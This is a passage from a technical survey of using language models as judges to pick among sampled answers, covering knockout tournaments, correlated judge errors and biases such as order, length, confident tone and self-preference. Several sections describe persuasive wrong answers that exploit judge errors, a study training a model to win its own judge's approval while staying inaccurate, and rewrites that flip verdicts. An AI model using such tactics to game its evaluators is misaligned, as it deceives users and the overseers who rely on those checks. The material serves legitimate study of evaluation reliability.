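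Training optimizes toward exploits much more strongly than sampling does. Best-of-N can only pick from answers the model already writes, so a padded answer would be among them only by chance. The training results show that such answers exist, but they don't show that they are common.

### A persuasive answer that wins nine matches in ten

The knockout recursion shows what even a rare persuasive answer does. Take the earlier example in which 10% of samples are correct and the judge prefers a correct answer to an ordinary wrong one 70% of the time. Now suppose 1 sample in 100 is a persuasive wrong answer that beats any rival, correct or not, 90% of the time. Let x_i be its share of the candidates left after i rounds. With one comparison per pair,

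x_{i+1} = x_i² + 2(0.9)·x_i(1 − x_i) = x_i + 0.8·x_i(1 − x_i).

If 1% of the sampled answers exploit an error in the judge and beat other answers 90% of the time, their share nearly doubles in each early round of a tournament. After six rounds it reaches 28%, which is the chance that one of them wins a bracket of 64. Deciding each match by a majority of five comparisons raises their chance of beating another answer from 90% to 99.1%.

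| Candidates (N) | Pool contains the persuasive answer | It wins, 1 vote per pair | It wins, 5 votes per pair | Correct answer wins, 1 vote | Correct answer wins, 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 29% | 46% |
| 64 | 47% | 28% | 46% | 35% | 46% |
| 256 | 92% | 65% | 91% | 24% | 9% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | 94% | nearly 100% | 4% | nearly 0% |

Without the persuasive answer, the correct answer's 4% at 1,024 candidates and one vote per pair would be 85%.

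Extra votes are worthwhile in a small pool because they help the correct answer beat its many ordinary rivals, and the persuasive wrong answer is usually absent. In a large pool, they help the persuasive answer by removing its only weakness, the one match in ten that it loses by chance. With 64 candidates, it already wins almost every time it is present, taking 46% of tournaments when it appears in 47%.

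A league would do no better here. The persuasive answer has a league score of 0.90 and a correct answer has 0.67, so a well-run league returns the persuasive answer nearly every time the pool contains it.

### A judge that is usually wrong

No single answer has to be special for a tournament to do harm. Suppose half the samples are correct, but the question contains a trap and the judge picks the correct answer in only 40% of mixed pairs. Each round now lowers the share of correct answers:

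p_{i+1} = p_i − 0.2·p_i(1 − p_i).

Accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, 40%, 35%, 31%, 26% and finally about 23% with 64 candidates. A user who kept the first sample would be right half the time. With five votes per pair, the judge's majority vote is right only 32% of the time, and the tournament's accuracy falls to about 8%. With unlimited votes, the tournament could succeed only if all 64 samples were correct.

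A judge that is right 60% of the time gives the mirror image, 77% with one vote per pair and 92% with five. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers both cases. If voters err independently, the majority's accuracy tends to 100% as voters are added when each is right more than half the time, and to zero when each is right less than half the time. Repeated voting therefore reduces random error but reinforces systematic error, and the user can't tell from the votes alone which kind is present, because a 5–0 verdict can favor either a trap or the correct answer.

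Iyengar derives a matching condition for judges that accept or reject single answers. Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a correct answer, and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In a very large pool, k calls do worse than one call exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

meaning that voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. That can happen when most judges share a mistake. Of 11,015 wrong answers to a set of MATH problems, a third got past at least six of eight judges. On GPQA, though, nine calls accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call did, so the condition holds on some tasks and fails on others.

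*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that using judges from different companies would fix the exploitable error. If the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, and are more likely to accept it the more plausible it looks, then the same is true of any panel of them, provided that an extra yes vote never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection. An answer that is nearly certain to fool every judge is therefore nearly certain to fool the panel.

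To test this, Zhou trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K to produce answers that it would itself approve, using a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three approved it, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before this training and 55% after. The 44% is more relevant to best-of-N, because the model had not yet been trained to persuade a judge, although these judges were small and saw one answer at a time.

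Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate worked far better than adding judges. It cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to about 1%. A sceptic can say that the error has moved again, since this judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-acceptance rate can be as high as its own error rate, which was low on grade-school problems but may not be on questions that need a large pool of candidates.

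### The reply from the tournament side

None of this contradicts the theorems. The knockout guarantee requires p_comp above 0.5, and p_comp is at most 0.1 in the first example and 0.4 in the second, so the guarantee covers neither. A hidden score is also harmless if correct answers are at the top of it. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves this for a round-robin. Suppose B candidates are unacceptable. If the judge gets every mixed pair (one acceptable answer and one unacceptable) right, each acceptable answer wins at least B matches and each unacceptable one wins at most B − 1, even if verdicts between unacceptable answers are inconsistent. The proof no longer holds if the judge gets even one mixed pair wrong.

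Chen and colleagues concede that one such answer can also break their league's guarantee. They argue that comparing two answers is more accurate than scoring one, so the league's assumption is weaker than what best-of-N requires, such as a perfect verifier.

That example sets too strict a requirement for best-of-N, which works in large pools if the very highest scores go to correct answers, even if it misjudges everything lower down. The league has the same requirement for its own scores, so the dispute is over which method more often gives wrong answers the top scores. If a judge that reads two solutions side by side notices a missing factor of seven, persuasive wrong answers should be rarer under comparison.

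Making the persuasive answer rarer helps a lot in practice. If it appears once in 1,000 samples instead of once in 100, it wins only 3% of brackets with 64 candidates. It wins 30% with 1,024, so the problem returns when the pool is about sixteen times larger. Someone who never samples more than 64 answers can reasonably treat this as a fix.

Chen and colleagues also expect their assumptions to hold for more questions as models improve. Better models also write more persuasive mistakes, but some evidence suggests this matters less when a selector ranks answers against each other. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often for 16 of 19 reward models. After he reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the effect disappeared, with the stronger model's wrong answers passing more often for only 9 of the 19. Both the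 correct and the wrong answers from the stronger model had scored higher.

### Four questions of fact

Both sides can accept every calculation above but disagree about how often real questions, judges and generators resemble the examples. That depends on four things that experiments can measure.

1. **Do a judge's mistakes cancel out?** The exponential guarantee needs repeated verdicts that vary independently and lean towards the correct answer. Guan and Du, who rely on a panel of judges, acknowledge that errors the judges share limit how far the jury theorem applies.
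2. **Does side-by-side comparison strengthen a judge's biases?** It may expose the decisive flaw in a solution, or it may make a longer or more polished answer look better than it would alone. Landesberg found that choosing between two answers directly recovers distinctions that separate grades hide, but also warns that comparison is "not universally safer".
3. **Does confidence track correctness?** An average link across all candidates isn't enough, because the selector returns the most extreme one, and the link has to survive there.
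4. **What happens to accuracy as pools grow?** The theorems predict a steady rise on questions that meet their assumptions. A persuasive answer that appears once in 100 samples predicts a peak somewhere around 32 to 64 candidates and then a fall, so the pool has to be large enough for the two predictions to separate.

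## Whether a judge's mistakes cancel out

The knockout bound shrinks exponentially as the judge repeats each comparison, but only if its errors are independent across repeats and it favours the correct answer on every mixed pair. If the judge makes the same mistake each time it sees a pair, repeating the comparison doesn't help. Computer scientists worked out what is possible in each case long before language models could act as judges.

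### Fresh errors and fixed errors

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) studies comparisons that come out wrong with some probability below one half, independently each time, even for the same pair. Repeating a comparison can therefore make the chance of error as small as the user wants. The obvious method repeats every comparison on the order of log(N/Q) times, where N is the number of items and Q is the chance of failure the user will accept. The paper proves that finding the best item takes only on the order of N log(1/Q) comparisons in total, so the number per item doesn't grow with N. Sorting the whole list takes on the order of N log(N/Q). One of the paper's methods for finding the best item is a knockout tournament, like the NBA championship, that compares each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third and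 so on. Few items remain in the later rounds, so the total stays below 3N comparisons. For 64 items, it is 177.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied the case where each pair has one verdict that never changes. Each verdict is more likely right than wrong, and errors on different pairs are independent. No method can reliably recover the exact order, because two neighbours are compared directly only once and that verdict may be wrong. But with high probability, the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts puts each of the N items within a constant times log N places of its true position.

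The chosen answer often only needs to be near the top of the true order. If one sample in ten is correct, a pool of 1,024 holds about 100 correct answers. If the true order puts them all first, an answer a few dozen places down is still correct.

Fixed errors also don't make a knockout with one comparison per pair less accurate, since no two candidates meet twice. In the earlier example, where the judge is right 70% of the time, a knockout among 1,024 candidates still has an 85% chance of picking a correct winner. The only loss is that raising K no longer helps.

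Both results require the judge's errors on different pairs to be independent. *Robust Max Selection* (Dang and Huang, 2024) drops that requirement. In its model, some items are corrupted, and a comparison involving a corrupted item can have any outcome. A procedure that uses only comparisons cannot distinguish a corrupted item that wins all its comparisons from the best item. The persuasive wrong answer that wins nine matches in ten is close to this case.

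### Asking the same judge again

Some of a language model's errors do change when it repeats a judgment. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median task had a rate of only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, but 28% of tasks had rates above 20%. It took 11 votes, on average, to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time. A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the flips may come from the order and not from chance.

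In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested repeated votes on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs with known answers, designed to mislead judges. They sampled each verdict several times with a fair amount of randomness and measured the correlation between a judge's errors, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if every vote on a pair is the same. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, or eight more pairs judged correctly.

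Yang and colleagues explain this by assigning each pair its own probability q that the judge is right. When the correlation is high, q is near 0 or 1 for most pairs, so later votes on a pair usually match the first. With q drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1), the model predicted the accuracy of repeated votes to within two points, whereas predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine points. The table applies their formula to a judge that is right 70% of the time on average.

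| Votes per pair | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if errors correlate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70.8% |

In the earlier knockout among 64 candidates, using five votes per pair instead of one raised the chance of a correct winner from 50% to 84%. If the votes' errors had a correlation of 0.7, five votes would raise it only to about 52%, while still requiring five times as many comparisons.

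Repeated judging helped more in other tests. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority vote of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run did on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it also beat the best single run. So some error averages out, though how much depends heavily on the judge and the task.

### Five judges looking for different things

Guan and Du tried to make the votes less alike by giving each judge a different aspect to compare. Their method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, runs a single-elimination bracket among eight candidates, and five judges vote on each match. On contest mathematics, the five aspects are handling of units, overall clarity, calculation mistakes, domain knowledge and edge cases. On other tasks, logical soundness and factual accuracy replace some of these.

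Each judge reads the pair in both orders and may answer that neither solution is better. If the two orders give different verdicts, the program picks a solution at random. A bracket of eight has 7 matches, so with 5 judges and 2 orders per match it takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 judging calls.

The judges were weaker than the two strong generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini's answers, and GPT-5-mini judged answers from GPT-5.2 and the small Qwen3-8B. The tasks were 150 problems from AIME, 93 from HMMT and 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), plus two chess tasks of 300 positions each. One chess task required the model to complete a legal move, and the other required it to find a strong move, which a chess engine scored.

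To see what the aspects contributed, Guan and Du reran the brackets with a judge that decided only which solution was better overall. It voted once per match in one version and five times in another, to equal the panel's number of votes. They also had the five aspect judges approve or reject candidates one at a time. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with eight candidates.

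| Generator and task | Majority vote | Aspect judges, one answer at a time | General judge, 1 vote per match | General judge, 5 votes per match | Aspect judges, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0 | 78.0 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9 | 36.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.2, HLE | 12.0 | 12.7 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2, legal chess moves | 52.7 | 62.0 | 59.3 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
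| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.7 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5 | 50.5 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HLE | 48.0 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, legal chess moves | 99.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 98.7 |

On AIME with GPT-5.2, the general judge got 100 of the 150 problems right with one vote per match and 104 with five, while the five aspect judges got 124. Across the eight rows, going from one general vote to five added 0.7 to 3.2 points, and switching from those five votes to the five aspect judges added another 2.0 to 13.3. The pattern was the same on the strong-move chess task, where GPT-5.2's chosen moves averaged 1.31 pawns of advantage with one general vote, 1.52 with five and 1.98 with the aspect judges.

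The general judge is the closest one here to the judge Chen and colleagues used. Even with five votes, it lost to plain majority voting in five of the eight rows, and it lost in all eight to the aspect judges that never compared two answers. So on these tasks, telling the judges what to look for mattered more than letting them see two solutions side by side. Comparison still helped the aspect judges, by 1.3 to 8.0 points. For the two strong generators, that advantage was statistically clear in 7 of 10 combinations of generator and task, counting the strong-move task.

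Guan and Du attribute the benefit of aspects to judges making different errors, whereas five draws from one judge tend to repeat the same error. Accuracy rose with the number of aspects on all five tasks, and no single aspect accounted for the gain, which is consistent with this explanation. But they didn't report how strongly the aspect judges' errors correlate. Each aspect prompt also told the judge to think out loud, and their description of the general question doesn't mention that instruction. Chen and colleagues found that verdicts without reasoning were less accurate, so part of the gap may come from each judge reading more carefully, not from mistakes cancelling out.

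The method didn't need a strong generator. With Qwen3-8B it solved 31.3% of AIME problems, against 28.7% for one-at-a-time approval and 21.3% for majority voting. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini also improved when they judged their own answers, and the aspect tournament beat voting and approval on every task. Users can also add their own aspects. A conciseness judge with triple weight shortened the chosen AIME solutions by 13% to 16%, and the number of problems solved on the two mathematics sets never fell by more than three.

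### How often the panel was right about a pair

When a correct candidate met a wrong one, the five-judge majority picked the correct one 78.4% (GPT-5.2 on HLE) to 92.3% (Gemini on legal chess moves) of the time. These are averages, so they don't establish the p_comp condition, which covers every pair. A lone correct answer among eight must win three matches, so it would win the bracket 48% of the time at 78.4% per match and 79% of the time at 92.3%.

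The single judges' preferences were free of cycles in 89% to 98% of triples, so they behaved much like a ranking. The random draw of the bracket also mattered little. Over five random brackets, GPT-5.2's AIME score ranged only from 80.7% to 84.0%, because most problems had several correct candidates and one unlucky pairing seldom removed them all. On HMMT's 93 problems, the range was wider relative to the gains, from 36.6% to 40.9%, and the approval method's score was at the bottom of that range.

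Changing the tournament format also made little difference, except for a full round-robin. On legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, single elimination scored 70.0%. Double elimination, where a candidate must lose twice, scored 72.3%, and a Swiss format, which pairs candidates with similar records, scored 70.3%. A full round-robin reached 75.7%, against an oracle ceiling of 80%. Guan and Du take this as a sign that single elimination captures most of the information in the comparisons. Measured from the 57.3% that a single sample scores, single elimination got 56% of the available gain, while the round-robin got 81% with four times as many matches.

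Those extra questions provide information about the judge's errors. The round-robin can still pick a correct answer that lost a match, but only if its other results make up for the loss. This happens when the judge's mistake was limited to one pair, but rarely when a wrong answer beats every other answer.

Guan and Du also found that accuracy mostly kept rising as they increased the pool size to 16. With 16 candidates from GPT-5.2, the tournament missed an available correct answer on only about 1% of AIME and HMMT problems. Most of the remaining failures there were problems that the generator never solved. HLE was much harder to judge. GPT-5.2 produced at least one correct answer on 28% of HLE questions, but the tournament chose a wrong one on nearly half of those. Guan and Du found that two recurring causes of such failures were narrow votes for the wrong answer and early matches between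 a correct candidate and another strong one.

A tournament uses up to about four times as many input tokens as approving solutions one at a time, because each judge reads two solutions twice. Its rounds also have to run one after another, while approvals can all run at once.

These pools are small, and four of the five tasks have answers that a program can check. Guan and Du didn't test code, summaries or long-form writing. The judge and generator came from the same company except when GPT-5-mini judged Qwen3-8B, so it's unclear whether a judge from another company would catch mistakes that a related model misses.

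### Panels from different companies

Statisticians express the value of a panel with shared errors as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. However large the panel, n_eff can't exceed 1/ρ. It describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

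*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between answers on 400 pairs from RewardBench, where the better answer is known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, while three equally accurate but independent judges would reach about 98%. Using frontier judges from different companies didn't help much, because they shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did.

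Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges (n_eff), from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three frontier judges alone, because the small models made many mistakes, even if different ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) got a similar result with nine judges from seven model families. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the panel was right 92.7% of the time. The best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, and the predicted accuracy for a panel of independent judges was 99.5%. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine agreed. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors on that task more alike.

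These panels also bear on Guan and Du's explanation. *SynthAVE* (2026) labelled product data with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a prompt helped less than adding a model family. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors on RewardBench than judges with different styles. However, their two styles differed in whether the judge graded the answers before comparing them. Prompts that ask about units or edge cases may make judges' errors differ more.

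A judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities over permitted answers and writes no reasoning. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-graded texts, 84 in all. The median grade from a jury of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the Decider's wrong answer on 73 of the 84. For Jev, a similar model from TypeSafe, the jury repeated 82 of 84 errors. The three judges' individual verdicts repeated the Decider's errors 86.5% of the time, while about 48% would be expected if the errors were independent.

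This jury graded texts against a rubric instead of comparing pairs, and the sample consists of the errors most likely to be shared. The human raters had also disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the errors may be disputes about the label. Still, adding votes didn't help on the full sets either, where no median jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

The newest judges have the same problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares judges with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems where people had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human preference on 22 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to match it on 8 pairs at any number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. A majority vote of five judges failed on 3. Haiku is by far the weaker of the two Claude models, so a more capable judge's mistakes don't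 necessarily cancel out.

The exponential guarantee needs independent votes, and judges' votes mostly aren't independent. In most of these measurements, five votes from one judge, or three from the leading companies' models, are worth between one and two independent votes, and on some pairs the extra votes only confirm a mistake. There is somewhat better evidence for the weaker condition, that a judge's errors on different pairs are unrelated, because Guan and Du's round-robin recovered correct answers that the knockout had lost. But that evidence comes from pools of eight answers, which would seldom include a wrong answthat only one sample in a hundred produces.

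## Whether side-by-side comparison strengthens a judge's biases

Many of a judge's repeated mistakes come from bias, a preference for some feature unrelated to whether the answer is right. If reading two answers together strengthens these preferences, a tournament could choose worse answers than a judge that grades them one at a time.

### Five common biases

| Bias | Example | Where it comes from |
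|---|---|---|
| Order | The judge picks whichever answer it reads first, even after the two swap places | The set-up |
| Length | A wrong two-page solution beats a correct half-page one | The answer |
| Confident tone | "It is clearly 12" beats "I think it is 14" when the answer is 14 | The answer |
| Flattery | An answer that praises the question beats a plain one | The answer |
| Own writing | A GPT judge rates a GPT answer higher than other judges do | Both |

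A larger pool can contain more extreme examples of any feature of the answers that a judge favours. The longest of 64 solutions is usually much longer than a typical one, so a judge that favours length can be misled more. Adding candidates doesn't give any of them a better position, because the program decides which answer the judge reads first. A judge may prefer its own writing because of familiar phrasing, which is in the answer, or because of a label naming the author, which is in the prompt.

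Order bias is still common in recent models. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, swapping the two replies changed 21% to 28% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 30% to 32% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Randomness would have changed some of those verdicts even without the swap.

The direction of the bias isn't fixed either. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that when swapping the order of two news summaries changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict, the model had chosen whichever came second in 273 pairs and whichever came first in 27. On Yagubyan's 29 tasks, the same model leaned towards the first answer on 21. A user therefore can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount.

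### The comparative trap

Comparison can help by directing the judge to the step where two solutions differ, such as the missing factor of seven in the contest problem. But the most noticeable difference may be superficial. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both possibilities with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may pick the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills. If the two speak equally well, seeing them together makes it easier to tell who is the better engineer.

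They tested this on two sets of answer pairs with human labels. From MT-Bench, which has ordinary chatbot answers, they used 1,131 human judgments. The adversarial part of LLMBar has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. Each judge either graded the two answers separately or read them together and picked one. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

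| Judge | LLMBar, separate | LLMBar, together | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 |

Every judge did better with comparison on ordinary answers but worse on misleading ones. The loss shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest, so it may be even smaller for current models. The gain on MT-Bench is probably overstated because the pointwise judge's grade counted as written, which makes ties likely. On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues instead averaged the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, which separates close answers better.

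On pairs like these, GPT-3.5 is wrong more often than right, so a tournament it judged would do worse with extra votes.

Jeong and colleagues then had the judge explain its reasoning, and they read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose but gave it too little weight. When GPT-4o reasoned before its verdict, its accuracy on the misleading pairs fell from 86% to 83%.

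The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyze each answer separately in writing, then compare the two answers with both analyses in view. On LLMBar this raised GPT-3.5's score from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%, but GPT-4o's by less than a point. On MT-Bench, two judges' scores stayed about the same and the other two fell by around 3 points. Asking for separate analyses while both answers were visible helped much less, so the benefit seems to come from reading each answer alone. A tournament can reuse each analysis in every match, so the method adds only one call per candidate. The 64-candidate knockout with four comparisons per pair would take 380 calls instead of 316.

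### Making a worse answer sound better

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing an answer's style would change a judge's preference. They recorded which answer the judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to keep every fact and error. Then they asked the judge again. The judges were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and every pairwise verdict combined the judgments from showing the answers in both orders.

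Rewriting an answer overturned about 35% of pairwise verdicts, with nearly the same rate for all three styles. When the judge graded the answers separately, rewriting changed the preferred answer in only 9% to 10% of cases. Large judges were affected too. An assertive rewrite flipped 42.5% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's pairwise verdicts.

MT-Bench has no objective measure of quality, so a flip isn't necessarily a mistake. The rewriting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was stronger than the models that wrote the answers and may have improved some answers. A judge that grades coarsely would make fewer justified flips as well as fewer mistaken ones.

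Their other test avoids these problems by using questions with three formatting rules that a program can check. When both answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the right verdict was a tie. Judges grading the answers separately gave them equal grades 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the judge. When comparing them directly, judges were allowed to declare a tie but did so only 2% to 7% of the time. Tripathi and colleagues then made answers that broke one, two or all three rules sound more assertive. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate grades barely changed.

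Yagubyan saw the same mismatch with two OpenAI judges, which often named a winner between answers whose average grades differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points out of ten. Landesberg interprets such cases as real distinctions that grades are too coarse to record. Judges can both detect real differences and invent false ones, but in the formatting test they were inventing them, since the program had confirmed that the answers were equally good.

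These judges gave verdicts without reasoning first and were grading compliance with formatting rules, where a confident tone is irrelevant. On programming problems, where one answer works and the other doesn't, the pairwise judge in *OpenDeepThink* stayed about 7 points ahead of judging each answer separately. Comparison seems to help when the difference that should decide the verdict is large relative to differences in style, and to hurt when it is small.

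### Current judges

Newer models still respond to presentation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested judges on 200 pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer also had source titles, citation markers or blocks of quoted evidence. GPT-5.5 picked the decorated answer 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%, although all three could call a tie. Extra length alone didn't produce the full effect.

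Zhao and colleagues also put the decoration on a wrong answer and compared it with a plain correct one. The judges chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time. The wrong answers were correct ones with the final result deliberately changed, and such errors are easier to catch than a plausible mistake in a long derivation. The result suggests that decoration rarely leads judges to choose an answer with an obvious error, but it doesn't show how often this happens when the error is subtle. Zhao and colleagues didn't grade the same answers separately, so they can't say whether comparison made the preference for decoration stronger.

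Longer answers also still tend to be judged better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then graded and ranked all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a higher grade. Longer medical answers may really be more complete, and Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished checking the rankings against physicians' opinions.

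### Preference for the judge's own writing

The same study measured self-preference by comparing where a judge ranked its own answer with where the other seven judges ranked it. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.3 places for a small Qwen model to 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers were shown without the names of the models that wrote them, and revealing the names reduced the bias by 0.09 places.

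GPT-5.6 Terra graded its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. Terra may be a strict grader, so this doesn't prove that ranking created its bias toward its own answers, but a check based only on grades would have missed that bias.

Other studies find that much of this preference isn't about authorship. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) took cases where a judge had voted for its own answer although it was the worse of the two, replaced that answer with an equally bad one by another model, and asked the judge again. Over 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference came from judges failing to recognise a bad answer, whoever wrote it. Larger models showed more true preference for their own answers. On 58 multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong, it gave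 its own answer a 65% chance of beating a correct one, and another model's wrong answer about 42%.

When one model writes and judges every candidate in a tournament, self-preference gives no answer an edge, because all the answers are the judge's own. The model still has difficulty recognising bad answers, most of all on questions it usually gets wrong. Self-preference matters more when several models contribute candidates. In their mixed set-up, Chen and colleagues had each model cast half of the votes, which should partly offset this bias.

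Familiar wording may explain some of the rest. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 pairwise comparisons with four families of open models. Each judge gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Judges also assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family. Controlling for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%, though the link is a correlation and may not be causal. If judges do favour text they find predictable, a model's judgments of its own samples would partly duplicate its confidence score and share some of that score's errors.

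In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so that none of the wording was their own, and then grade one another's selections. Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their grades on two neighbouring points of the scale. Labelling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its grade by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had made it. The judges saw one selection at a time, so separate grading has biases too. A tournament can avoid this labelling bias by leaving out of the prompt which model wrote each answer.

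### What swapping the order fixes

The tournaments described earlier guard against order bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Some protocols, such as the one in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), record a win only if both verdicts agree.

Suppose the log-odds of the judge choosing a correct answer over a wrong one start at +1. Reading the correct answer first adds 1, and reading it second subtracts 1. A much longer wrong answer subtracts 1.5. The chance of choosing the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the total.

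| Pair | Correct answer chosen when first | Chosen when second | Both verdicts correct | Both verdicts wrong | Verdicts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 88% | 50% | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Wrong answer much longer | 62% | 18% | 11% | 31% | 58% |

When the answers are equally long, a judge that picks the same one in both orders is right 88% of the time, compared with 69% for a single verdict in a random order.

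When the wrong answer is longer, a single verdict in a random order is right 40% of the time, but verdicts that agree in both orders are right only 27% of the time. The judge favors the longer answer in both orders, so checking for agreement, which is meant to catch unreliable verdicts, misses this bias. Settling disagreements with a coin flip brings overall accuracy back to 40%. A judge with the same length bias but no order bias would be right 38% of the time, so judging in both orders leaves the length bias essentially untouched.

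Swapping can also show how much a judge depends on order. A judge that ignores order and picks the same answer with probability p each time will reverse its verdict on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is at most half. Awuni and colleagues' judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. If Gemma's choices did not depend on content, that rate would mean it chose the first answer about 88% of the time. Treating these pairs as ties cancels the order bias, but it also discards any information the verdicts contained about the answers.

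### Ties, criteria and abstention

Allowing ties helps only if the judge uses them, and Tripathi and colleagues' judges seldom did. Stricter instructions can make a judge call too many ties. Zhao and colleagues wrote a series of increasingly firm prompts telling the judge to ignore citations. The firmest stopped the judges from rewarding decoration, but on pairs where human readers agreed that the plain answer was moderately better, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time and called nearly all the others ties. If a tournament settled those ties by coin flip, its choices on such pairs would be close to random. The correct answer still won at least 93% of the time when the other was clearly wrong, so the problem matters most for essays and reports, where answers differ in degree.

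The judges recovered most of the lost distinctions when a model first rewrote both answers as plain records of their claims and evidence, and the judges compared those records. They again chose the better answer at least 97% of the time, but the method used about four times as many tokens.

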